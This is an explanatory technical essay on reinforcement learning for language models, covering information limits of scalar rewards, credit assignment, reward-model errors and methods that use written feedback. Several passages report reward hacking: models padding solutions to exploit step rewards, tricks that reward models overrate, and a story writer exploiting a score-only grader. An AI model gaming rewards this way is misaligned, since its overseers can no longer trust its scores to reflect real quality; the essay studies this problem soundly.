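Pretraining provides far more information per token than training on scores. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a score, so it receives less than 0.0001 bits per token, at least 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For agents that write a million tokens per task, Ord puts the ratio on the order of a million.

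Long replies don't help a policy gradient get around this limit, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) shows. Each reply's update is the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ multiplied by the advantage $A$. The direction depends only on the reply and the network, and the developer has both before any checker sees the reply. Everything the update contains about what counts as a good reply therefore enters through $A$:

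$$I(\text{update};\, \text{reward function}) \le H(A) \le \log_2 K$$

Here $I$ is the information that the update contains about the reward function, given the training so far, $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage, and $K$ is the number of values the advantage can take. With 8 possible values, a reply provides at most 3 bits, however long it is.

If training takes in so little, a small number of adjustable parameters should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes each weight matrix $W$ of the network and adds a product of two thin matrices:

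$$W' = W + \gamma\, UV$$

At rank 1, the smallest setting, $U$ is a single column and $V$ is a single row. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then has 8,192 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. For Llama-3.1-8B, rank 1 leaves about 3 million trainable parameters out of 8 billion.

The company trained this model on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 replies each, which provided at most 320,000 bits, or one per reply. Rank-1 training reached the same peak accuracy as training the whole network, within the noise of the runs. When the model instead learned from large sets of demonstrations, low-rank versions fell behind as they ran out of capacity. At the same rate, the 5.3 million replies DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero provided at most 5.3 million bits, about two thirds of a megabyte.

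The bit count is roughly right, but few bits can still be enough, depending on how much the model has to learn. Choosing among 1,000 methods the model already knows how to use takes about 10 bits. Learning the meanings of 10,000 foreign words, with 10,000 possible meanings for each, takes about 133,000 bits.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, reaches a similar conclusion. According to the essay, all the bits in a score concern success at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern incidental wording. Scores therefore work well when the desired behaviour is close to what the model already does, but they could not teach it a language from scratch.

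The essay supports this by noting that fine-tuning a model on its own successful replies, which gives a signal on every token, works less well than a policy gradient. That is weak evidence. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, a refined form of such fine-tuning finished within a point of GRPO. The extra signal also adds little information, because the model wrote those tokens itself. The only new information is the checker's verdict on which replies were correct, and the policy gradient uses that too.

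Ord himself cautions that the counts are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is not. He guesses that the loss will show up as less breadth, with models improving more on the tasks developers chose than on everything else.

Training on scores may also take a lot of computing power for the improvement it brings. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from benchmark data on OpenAI's reasoning models that a gain that takes 100 times more computing power when the model is used typically takes 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on this kind of scaling.

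### Which part of the reply earned the score

Basic GRPO gives every token of a reply the same advantage, so it doesn't directly help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a reply earned or lost the reward. The model can still learn, because a choice that makes no difference appears about equally often in successes and failures, and the updates to it cancel out over time. However, this takes many replies.

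Suppose a solution has 100 steps and only one of them affects whether it succeeds. At that step the model picks method A or method B equally often. Solutions with A succeed 60% of the time and those with B 40%. After $n$ replies with each method, the observed difference in success rates has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.48/n}$. The true difference of 0.2 reaches twice that error at $n = 48$, so it takes about 96 replies to see with any confidence that A is better. Meanwhile, the training updates to the other 99 steps are pure noise.

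Value estimates can speed this up. Let $V_t$ be the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from the end of step $t$. The advantage of step $t$ is then $V_t - V_{t-1}$. Suppose this probability is 0.5 at the start of a four-step solution and then goes to 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The third step gets an advantage of −0.5, while the others get 0, +0.1 and −0.1. The advantages of all $T$ steps always add up to

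$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t - V_{t-1}) = r - V_0$$

which is the advantage the whole reply would get if the baseline were the model's success rate on the problem. Accurate value estimates therefore leave the total credit unchanged and move it to the steps that earned it.

Schemes without this property encourage padding. If a judge gives 0.1 for every sound step, a solution with 20 trivial steps gets 2 points and one with 10 useful steps gets 1. Under the formula above, a trivial step gets nothing because it doesn't change the probability of success. Models are known to exploit step rewards in practice, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) cites earlier work that reports this.

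The values are hard to estimate. Setlur and colleagues did it by completing each solution many times from every step, which requires much more sampling. A value network like PPO's avoids those completions, but it has to predict success from half-written text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* claims that such networks do worse than GRPO-style updates in language models, but offers no experiment. People can label the steps by hand, but *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls reliable labels prohibitively expensive.

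TANGO, a method from 2025, trains a second model to judge each step of a solution. That model is rewarded only when its overall verdict on the solution agrees with the answer key, so nobody has to label steps. The model that writes the solutions receives the step scores in addition to the usual outcome reward. Zhang and colleagues compare TANGO with GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, average |
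|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 25.8 | 27.5 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 37.0 | 32.3 |
| TANGO, outcome and step scores | 46.1 | 33.5 |

Step scores added 9.1 points on Qwen but only 1.2 on Llama, and the averages had standard deviations of about 2 points across three runs. TANGO took 40 hours of training and GRPO took 32. With 8 more hours, GRPO's score on MATH-500 rose from 74.6 to at most 75.2, compared with 81.4 for TANGO, so the extra time doesn't explain the Qwen result. However, the Qwen figures for both methods come from TANGO's developers.

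Step scores can also hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which replaces step scores with written comments, scored 84.6 on MATH-500. Adding step scores lowered the result to 82.6. A likely reason is that a step judge sometimes disagrees with the final outcome, so the model gets credit for steps that don't help it reach a correct answer.

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a judge can find the faulty step. Their judge read 800 failed solutions by a small Qwen model and flagged the first error in each. The small model then retried each solution four times from just before the flagged step and four times from just after it. Retries from before the step succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% from after it. With randomly chosen steps, the two rates were 9.1% and 9.7%. The judge was therefore finding real errors, although most retries failed from either starting point.

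They also turned the judge's estimate into partial credit for wrong solutions. If $q_k$ is the judge's probability that the first error is in step $k$ of an $n$-step solution, and $q_0$ its probability that there is no error, the solution's progress is

$$q_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} q_k\,\frac{k-1}{n}$$

For a ten-step solution, suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to step 6, 0.3 to step 9 and 0.1 to no error. The progress is $0.1 + 0.6\times 0.5 + 0.3\times 0.8 = 0.64$. The reward for a wrong solution was half its progress, here 0.32, and the reward for a correct one was 1.

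After 50 training steps on 1,758 hard problems, the model trained with this reward scored 75.7% on MATH-500, against 75.3% with the answer key alone, a difference well within noise. The reward doubled the time per training step, from about 4 minutes to 8. The scheme uses the location of the error only to grade the solution. Every token still receives the same advantage, so the experiment doesn't show what assigning credit to the right step would have achieved.

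### Different faults with the same score

A single score doesn't identify what was wrong with a reply, even when we know where it went wrong. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one reply that is correct but redundant and another that is compact but full of typos. Both might score 0.8. If the other replies to the same prompt score 0.4, these two get the same positive advantage, and the update makes redundancy and typos more likely along with whatever was good about them.

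Comparing scores across several replies can still show which faults lowered them, if the faults vary independently. This is possible, for example, when redundancy and typos each lower the score by 0.2 and a group contains one reply with neither fault, one with only redundancy, one with only typos, and one with both.

| Reply | Score | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|
| Compact, no typos | 1.0 | +0.2 |
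| Redundant, no typos | 0.8 | 0 |
| Compact, with typos | 0.8 | 0 |
| Redundant, with typos | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The two compact replies have a combined advantage of +0.2 and the two redundant ones −0.2, so the update favours compact writing. The totals are the same for the replies without typos and those with them, so it also favours writing without typos. But if the model produces only the two kinds of reply that score 0.8, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing about either fault, whereas a sentence of criticism on a single reply would have identified that reply's fault.

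Zhang and colleagues argue more formally that many different replies must share the same score, because a score compresses a long chain of reasoning into one number. The difference in dimensions doesn't strictly imply this. There are only countably many finite texts, so every reply could in principle have its own real number, and the decimals of a score could even encode an entire critique. Training couldn't use that information, because the policy gradient only multiplies by the score and never decodes it. The limit therefore lies in how training uses the score as well as in the score itself. For the same reason, a more precise score adds little. Ord notes that a 32-bit reward could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

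Their example is the equation $2x + 5 = 13$. One solution moves the 5 across without changing its sign and writes $2x = 13 + 5$. Another gives $x = 3$ without intermediate steps. Both get a score of 0.2, while the written feedback identifies the sign error in the first and the missing steps in the second. Written feedback can also overlook an error. The correct answer is 4, but the comment on the second solution doesn't mention that 3 is wrong.

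The ablations in *STRIDE* help separate the effect of the location from that of the explanation. When a solution failed, the model restarted it partway through, and the new attempt was scored against the answer key. In some runs the model also saw a written assessment of the steps so far. These are the scores on MATH-500.

| Where the model restarted | Without comments | With comments |
|---|---|---|
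| No restarts (GRPO) | 74.6 | – |
| At the flagged step | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| At every step up to the flagged one | 79.1 | 84.6 |

Adding comments raised the score by 3.7 points with a single restart point and by 5.5 with several, so the explanation helped beyond what the location alone provided. Choosing more restart points without comments helped about as much as adding comments at a single point. The comparison covers one model family and one benchmark.

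Luo and colleagues raise two further objections to scores. The first is that scores from different tasks may not share a scale, since praise is easier to earn on simple arithmetic than on a hard programming task. GRPO largely avoids this problem by comparing replies only with other replies to the same prompt. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that much human feedback is mixed or uncertain, such as a user's suggestion that the model might try again, so any number a developer assigns to it is partly arbitrary. Keeping the feedback as text avoids that choice, but *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models may learn to follow critiques even when the critiques are wrong.

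### Several values in one number

Luo and colleagues open their paper with the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It holds that one can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single scalar signal. Silver, Sutton and colleagues went further, arguing in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising reward could account for intelligence in general. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*, rejecting the assumption that the reward can be a single number and arguing for models with several explicit objectives.

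Suppose a developer wants an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. One reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.6 for each. Both replies average 0.6, so training on the average treats them as equally good. Someone who sees only the average can't tell that the first reply is much riskier.

Defenders of scalar rewards can answer that the model has to give one reply. If its choices are consistent, so that preferring $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ means preferring $a$ to $c$, they form a ranking, and a single number per reply can represent any finite ranking. Keeping two scores only postpones deciding how to weigh one against the other.

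The answer is sound for choices between known outcomes but less so when a reply only might do harm. Suppose a helpful reply earns 1, a harmful one −1,000 and a refusal 0. A model that maximises the expected reward will help whenever the probability of harm $p$ satisfies

$$(1-p) - 1000\,p > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \tfrac{1}{1001}$$

A larger penalty lowers the threshold but never brings it to zero, so no finite penalty can give avoiding harm absolute priority. Few developers would want that priority in practice, because almost every reply carries some risk and the model would refuse nearly everything.

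A more practical goal is to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping expected harm below a fixed limit. One way to do this is to maximise helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harm, raising $\lambda$ when harm exceeds the limit and lowering it when harm is below the limit. Each update still uses a single number, but the developer needs separate measurements of help and harm to adjust $\lambda$.

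Conflicts between people raise a different problem. Suppose users ask a model to comment on their poems. Half want blunt criticism and half want encouragement. Both groups rate three possible replies, where 0 means the reply is no better than no reply at all.

| Reply | Users who want criticism | Users who want encouragement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt criticism | +5 | −9 | −2 |
| Warm praise | −9 | +5 | −2 |
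| A few vague remarks | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The vague remarks have the highest average, so a model trained on it would learn to give everyone a reply that nobody wants.

RLHF usually collects comparisons, so it would not even record how strongly users feel. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 99.97% of the users who want encouragement would choose the vague remarks over blunt criticism, compared with 0.25% of those who want criticism. When the two groups' choices are pooled, the vague remarks win 50.1% of the time, and the fitted reward model gives all three replies almost the same score.

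If 60% of users want criticism, blunt criticism wins about 60% of its comparisons with either alternative and gets the highest score. Long training without a KL penalty would then lead the model to give everyone blunt criticism, including the 40% who hate it. In a review of the problems with RLHF, Casper and colleagues (2023) say one of the method's fundamental limitations is that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society.

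Pooled preferences may not form a ranking. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three replies in the orders $a, b, c$; $b, c, a$; and $c, a, b$. Two thirds of people then prefer $a$ to $b$, two thirds prefer $b$ to $c$, and two thirds prefer $c$ to $a$. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, however many comparisons the developer collects.

Each person in these examples still has a consistent ranking. A single score can handle the poem example if the prompt specifies which kind of comment the poet wants, because the reward may depend on the prompt. The problem there comes from pooling the preferences of people who want different things. Pooling is unavoidable when one reply has to serve everybody, as with a notice to an entire town. Someone must then decide how much weight to give each group, and written feedback or separate scores only make that decision easier to see.

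### When the score is wrong

The score may misjudge a reply even if everyone agrees on what a good reply is. Answer keys and critiques can both be wrong, so errors are not unique to single-number scores. They matter so much in this kind of training because the model is trained to raise its score, even where the score is wrong.

RLHF can strongly amplify a reward model's mistake. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose that 1 reply in 1,000 uses a trick that the reward model overrates by 3 points, and that replies otherwise score the same. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the trick by $e^3 \approx 20$, and about 2% of replies use it. With $\beta = 0.5$ the share is 29%, and with $\beta = 0.3$ it is 96%. The reward model is the same in all three cases, but at $\beta = 0.3$ it overrates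 nearly every reply.

Known errors include a preference for long replies, and Agnihotri and Kapoor cite work on judges that a single token can fool. Their own remedy is calibration. A judge is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the replies to which it gives 0.8 are in fact correct. Their judge, a model with about 26 billion parameters, reads a problem and a solution and computes the probability $p$ that the final answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. They average over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", since models tend to favour one position, and then adjust the result:

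$$r = \sigma\big(a\,\log\tfrac{p}{1-p} + b\big)$$

Fitting on labelled solutions from other models gave $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$, which change a raw probability of 0.80 to 0.71. The paper's abstract mentions about a hundred labels, but the training runs used a fit on 1,024.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B four times for 100 steps each, changing only the reward. The scores are percentages of MATH-500 problems solved, and the untrained model's score is included for comparison.

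| Reward | 1 try | 4 tries |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 85.2 |
| Random scores | 72.8 | 85.8 |
| Ordinary language model as judge, also calibrated | 75.5 | 88.4 |
| Calibrated decision model | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 89.2 |

The calibrated judge did as well as the answer key, with a 95% interval for the difference from −1.75 to +1.5 points. The run with random scores barely improved, so the gain came from the content of the reward. The model also showed no sign of exploiting the judge. Over the 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy, whereas exploitation would have pushed it above.

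The experiment doesn't establish that calibration caused the gain. Both judges went through the same calibration, and no run used either one uncalibrated. Calibration also leaves the order of replies within a group unchanged, so any effect must come from changing the gaps between their scores. The better judge separated correct from wrong replies slightly more reliably, which may matter more than calibration, and its 1.3-point lead over the ordinary one could be chance. The results come from one run per reward on mathematics alone, with a judge about 15 times the size of the trained model that the researchers' own company had built. A hundred steps may also be too few for exploitation to appear.

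Calibration is a property of averages, so a calibrated judge can still be exploited. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to 1,000 solutions, of which 800 are correct. It is perfectly calibrated on them even if 20 of the 200 wrong ones share a trick that always gets 0.8. On a hard problem where honest attempts score 0.3, the trick scores higher, so training makes it more common. Once it is common, far fewer than 80% of the solutions scored 0.8 are correct, and the judge is no longer calibrated.

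Agnihotri and Kapoor found a milder failure when the problems changed. On the 1,758 hard problems, their judge gave solutions an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. A model trained with rewards only from this judge reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key, though one run each is too few to show whether the difference is real. On programming tasks, only 74% of the answers that the judge scored above 0.9 were right, perhaps because it read the code without running it. Refitting the two parameters on 100 labelled programming answers cut the average gap between score and accuracy from 0.142 to 0.090.

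## Adding written feedback to the score

The policy gradient can't use written feedback directly, because it multiplies each reply's update direction by a number. A developer has to turn the feedback into changes in token probabilities. Most methods rely on the fact that a language model's predictions change when a criticism appears in its prompt. The developer can measure that change or train on what the model writes as a result.

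### Finding the faulty words

Xu and colleagues published an early method of this kind, Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), in 2023. The model processes the same flawed reply twice, once with a prompt that includes the true criticism, as if the task were to write a reply that deserves it, and once with a prompt that includes false praise. A token that caused the criticism tends to be more probable after the criticism than after the praise. In the paper's example, the reply has a lower-case "a" that should be a capital, and the model gives it a much higher probability when the prompt contains the criticism.

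CUT marks a token as faulty if

$$p(y_t \mid \text{criticism}) > \lambda\, p(y_t \mid \text{praise})$$

With $\lambda = 2$, a token with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1 is marked, because 0.6 is more than twice 0.1. An ordinary word with probabilities 0.95 and 0.94 is not. The model learns the unmarked tokens as if they came from a demonstration and gets a penalty for the marked ones.

CUT penalizes a marked token by raising $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This lowers the token's logit in proportion to $p$, whereas the policy gradient's penalty lowers it in proportion to $1-p$. CUT's penalty shrinks as the token becomes less likely, so it lacks the unbounded push of plain penalties on stored replies. But it is strongest on tokens the model is nearly sure of. At a probability of 0.99, CUT's penalty, before weighting, lowers the logit by 0.99 times the step size, compared with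 0.01 times for the policy gradient. This probably explains why training failed to converge when Xu and colleagues penalized every token of a bad reply, since most of those tokens were ordinary words and correct grammar.

Training LLaMA2-13b with CUT on 1,317 judgments raised its AlpacaEval score from 1.87 to 61.06. The model started so low because it was only pretrained and hadn't learned to answer prompts. But practice in answering can't explain the whole gain, because training it to imitate the same replies and then predict the judgments raised the score only to 7.11, and the best alternative reached 10.22. Models that already answered well had less to gain. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, went from 93.79 to 94.09.

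Xu and colleagues also compared CUT with DPO on 1,000 prompts with four replies each. DPO learned from GPT-4's scores and CUT from GPT-4's criticisms. CUT finished 37.54 points ahead on AlpacaEval with one starting model and 23.04 points ahead with another. The researchers warn that a fair comparison is hard because the two kinds of data have different formats and may differ in quality. The dataset's original written judgments mostly praised the replies and worked less well, so GPT-4 wrote new, more critical ones for CUT. DPO used the original scores, so only CUT's data had been adapted to suit the method.

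### Rereading a reply with the feedback in view

CUT mostly learned from a fixed set of judgments, whereas Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use a related comparison during reinforcement learning. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), begins like GRPO, with a group of replies to one prompt. Running the code or checking the answer produces feedback $f$, such as an error message and the input that caused it. The software then builds a longer prompt by adding a successful reply from the same group or, if there is none, the error message.

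The model writes nothing new at this point. It recomputes the probabilities in its original reply as though it were writing that reply in answer to the longer prompt. The advantage of token $k$ at position $t$ is

$$A_t(k) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(k \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This is the formula of on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is the same model with the feedback in its prompt. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and its code included $n$. The feedback was "Don't include n." With that feedback in the prompt, the tokens that extended the range to $n$ became much less probable, while the probabilities of most other tokens hardly changed.

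The formula gives an advantage to every possible next token, including those the model did not draw. At one position, the average change in the logit of token $k$ is proportional to

$$\pi_k\Big(A_k - \sum_j \pi_j A_j\Big)$$

This matters most when the model's second choice is also wrong, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.50, 0.45, 0.04 and 0.01. Suppose the feedback raises the probability of the right answer to 0.85, with the other three at 0.05 each.

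| Option | Probability | Probability with feedback | Logit change, plain penalty | Logit change, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer the model drew | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.11 |
| Second wrong answer | 0.45 | 0.05 | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| Third wrong answer | 0.04 | 0.05 | +0.04 | +0.09 |
| Right answer | 0.01 | 0.85 | +0.01 | +0.07 |

The plain penalty mostly promotes the second wrong answer. SDPO lowers the logits of both leading wrong answers and raises that of the right one, although the model never drew it. The right answer still gains slowly at first, because the update weights every option by its current probability. (The version that Hübotter and colleagues ran replaces this log ratio with a symmetric measure of distance, which made training more stable.)

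The paper tests SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems. Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO, and SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many replies. Training and final scoring apparently used the same problems, with feedback from a random half of the tests and final scores from the full set. That is fair to both methods, but it weakens the paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% without practice on these problems.

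A model that acts as its own teacher can drift, since each update also changes the teacher. When nothing limited these changes, SDPO peaked at 36.1% and eventually diverged. It reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the starting model, and 49.3% or 50.6% with a teacher that slowly followed the student, depending on how the researchers slowed it down. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, groups SDPO with OPSD, a method that shows a frozen teacher the reference solution.

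### SDPO without written feedback

SDPO can also run on right-or-wrong scores alone, using a successful reply from the group as feedback for the failed ones. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct this way on four sciences and on tool use, and report overall scores of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. Averaging the paper's per-task best scores within five hours of training gives 70.0% for SDPO and 66.8% for GRPO.

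| Task | Qwen3-8B: SDPO / GRPO | Olmo3-7B: SDPO / GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 80.9 / 74.5 | 80.0 / 56.7 |
| Physics | 75.6 / 72.7 | 66.1 / 63.3 |
| Biology | 56.8 / 59.9 | 52.8 / 55.8 |
| Materials science | 78.4 / 77.1 | 79.1 / 75.0 |
| Tool use | 68.5 / 67.7 | 62.1 / 65.0 |

SDPO scored lower than GRPO in biology with both models and in tool use with Olmo. Chemistry with Olmo accounts for about 70% of SDPO's total lead, and without it the average lead falls from 3.3 points to 1.0. SDPO's replies were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's.

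Other researchers had tested SDPO by August 2026, with mixed results. *I-SDPO* (2026) proposes a rival method, so its developers had no obvious reason to exaggerate SDPO's performance. On questions from the same science collection, they measured 65.74% for SDPO and 56.67% for GRPO, a larger lead than Hübotter and colleagues had found. Their own method reached 70.31%. It relies less on the teacher as the policy improves and uses only the ordinary reward for groups that contain both correct and wrong replies, which supports the case for keeping penalties based on scores.

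*Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that the entropy of a related method, RLSD, fell almost to zero by step 250. A hybrid of self-distillation and a policy gradient avoided this collapse and beat GRPO on every benchmark in the comparison. Its developers credit applying the teacher's signal only to replies with a positive advantage and reducing the signal's weight later in training.

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favorable test of SDPO. The researchers trained models to imitate people in social situations such as haggling over a price, where the feedback was a judge's opinion instead of an error message. SDPO's scores collapsed on most measures. Adding GRPO's advantages helped, but the combination still did worse than the researchers' own method. Outside results support SDPO's lead over GRPO on science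 questions, but that lead doesn't extend to every kind of feedback.

### Learning from a second attempt

SDPO only recomputes the probabilities of a reply the model has already written. Song and colleagues instead have the model write a second reply. In their setting, reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), the model answers, a judge writes a critique, and the model answers again with the critique in its prompt. Critiques are available only during training, so the aim is to improve the model's first answer.

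Running reinforcement learning on the whole exchange and rewarding both attempts teaches the model to use critiques that it won't get later. The update for a revised reply raises its probability given the prompt, the failed attempt and the critique, while a first attempt depends on the prompt alone. The objective also does little to encourage early success, because in most of these experiments the exchange ended at the first success, and success on either attempt brought the same total reward of 1.

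RLTF's self-distillation method trains the model to produce the revised reply directly from the original prompt, without the critique. The advantage is the revised reply's reward minus the average reward of the *first* attempts. If 2 of 8 first attempts succeed and all 8 revisions do, each revision gets an advantage of +0.75. If the baseline were the average reward of the revisions, every advantage would be zero in this case, even though it is where the critiques worked best. Importance weights would in theory correct for the missing critique, but they made training unstable, so the method omits them, which leaves some bias.

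A different method, from Song and colleagues, also trains the model to predict the judge's critique token by token. The model can then learn from every token of a failed reply's critique, even if the whole group of replies failed. Xu and colleagues had tried a similar method that also trained the model to imitate the flawed replies, and it cut LLaMA2-chat-13b's AlpacaEval score from 81.09 to 33.21. Song and colleagues have the model imitate only the critiques and use reinforcement learning for the replies.

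They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on logic puzzles, mathematics and stories. The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were correct, except for LitBench, where a model grades the first attempts at stories from 1 to 10.

| Task | No training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
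| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

On most tasks, two-attempt GRPO improved first attempts no more than ordinary GRPO did, though Binary Matrix was a clear exception. Both attempts use the same parameters, so a skill the model learns while revising can carry over to first attempts, but this evidently didn't happen on the other two puzzles.

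The gains from RLTF are very large on puzzles and modest in mathematics, where the test problems differ more from the training problems. A model trained to predict critiques can also critique its own reply and revise it. Doing so raised accuracy further on both tasks tested, but the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

### Asking for a reply that deserves praise

In September 2025, Luo and colleagues proposed collecting replies with written feedback and training the model to produce each reply from a prompt that begins with the feedback on it. The method uses no second attempt and no advantage. The model learns to produce replies described as "incoherent and incomplete" as well as replies described as "accurate and clear", so at test time the prompt begins with praise.

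If $c$ is the comment, the ideal result of this training is

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

Suppose 20% of a model's replies are good and earn a certain praising comment 90% of the time, while the rest earn it 5% of the time. When the prompt asks for that praise, good replies make up $0.18/(0.18+0.04)$, or 82%, of the total. Luo and colleagues then repeat the process online. The model writes replies with praise in the prompt, the judge comments on them, and the model trains on the new pairs of replies and comments.

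The trained model's accuracy depended on the comments. It solved 68.5% of MATH-500 after praise and 17.1% after harsh criticism. An ordinary instruction-tuned model scored about 77% with either.

Luo and colleagues prove that the ideal policy for a given praise $c^+$ maximises a scalar reward, $\log p(c^+ \mid x, y)$, with a KL penalty, even though their paper's title refers to learning without scalar rewards. The method avoids computing this reward, but training still favours whatever the judge tends to praise, and repeating the online rounds strengthens the effect. If one kind of reply is praised 90% of the time and another 80%, ten ideal rounds multiply the odds of the first against the second by $(0.9/0.8)^{10} \approx 3.2$.

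Such a loop occurred in the experiments when the requested praise mentioned conciseness. Short replies earned that praise, the next round made replies shorter still, and training became unstable. Removing comments about length stopped this. The experiments also relied on scores to prepare the data. The offline stage kept only prompts with both correct and incorrect replies, and numerical scores determined which comments counted as praise.

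### The words or the judge

A critique such as "the answer should be 4" gives the model part of a demonstration, and the person or program that wrote it had to know the answer. Testing whether written feedback works better than scores therefore requires comparing feedback and scores from the same source.

Luo and colleagues come close to this by having GPT-5-nano write comments and, in the same response, give the scores used for GRPO training. The comments and scores worked about equally well. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.7% on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with comments and 38.4% when trained with scores. On three general reasoning benchmarks, it averaged 47.8% with comments and 43.9% with scores, but the gap fell to 0.3 points when the model trained with GRPO first had its own round of training on correct replies.

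Sun and colleagues found a clearer advantage for written feedback. Their method, DITTO, puts a first draft and a revision written after the judge's comments into one GRPO group. Across ten tasks in simulating people, DITTO averaged 0.726, compared with 0.678 for GRPO with scores from the same judges, and it was ahead on eight of the ten. It was also better at keeping a character's secrets, which ordinary GRPO made the model worse at. However, DITTO adds a revision of every draft, so it learns from about twice as many replies per prompt. Each score also comes from only 100 test examples.

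A trained model can also outperform its judge. GPT-5-nano, which judged nine of the ten tasks, averaged only 0.469 on the set. Sun and colleagues say that DITTO beat it on every task, though their table shows DITTO slightly behind in predicting pupils' mistakes (0.560 to 0.580). DITTO therefore did more than copy the judge's skill. This comparison doesn't establish that the written feedback helped, because the model trained on scores alone also had a higher average than the judge.

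Song and colleagues used a judge about 29 times the size of the learner, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. To test the value of the critiques, they replaced each one with a sentence that only stated whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse, so the content of the critiques mattered, not just the chance to try again. But a large model can put its own knowledge of a solution into a critique, and this test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from that knowledge and how much from delivering it as written feedback.

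Error messages avoid the problem because they don't reflect a preferred way to solve the task. Hübotter and colleagues varied what the self-teacher saw and scored the student after 60 steps. The student reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with the model's own successful replies alone, and 48.3% with both. GRPO's final score was 41.2%. On this evidence, error messages do no better than a score when they are the only feedback, and most of SDPO's lead comes from combining them with correct examples.

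Averaging SDPO's advantages over each reply leaves a single number per reply, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, though by less than full SDPO did. So the feedback improved the per-reply number, and giving each token its own number improved training further.

Written feedback can also be used earlier, to train the reward model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert whose time is scarce. The reward model, a second copy of Qwen3-8B, learned to grade stories by training on Opus's assessments, and its grades were used to train the first copy. Every few hundred steps, Opus assessed new stories, and the reward model trained on those assessments too.

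With a grader that learned the expert's full written reasoning from 20,000 initial assessments and 10,000 more per round, the writer improved as much as it did when the expert graded every story. When the grader learned only the scores from the same amount of data, the writer began to exploit it within 200 steps in every round, so the expert's opinion of the stories fell while the grades kept rising. In a smaller test, a grader that learned from the expert's comments alone did as well as one that learned from both comments and scores.

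The expert was the same in both cases, so a more knowledgeable judge can't explain this result. However, one grader wrote out its reasoning before giving a grade and the other produced a number directly, so some of the robustness may come from the extra computation. Each method had only one or two runs. In both cases the writer learned from one number per story, so the experiment supports using words to build a better score but doesn't test replacing the score with words.

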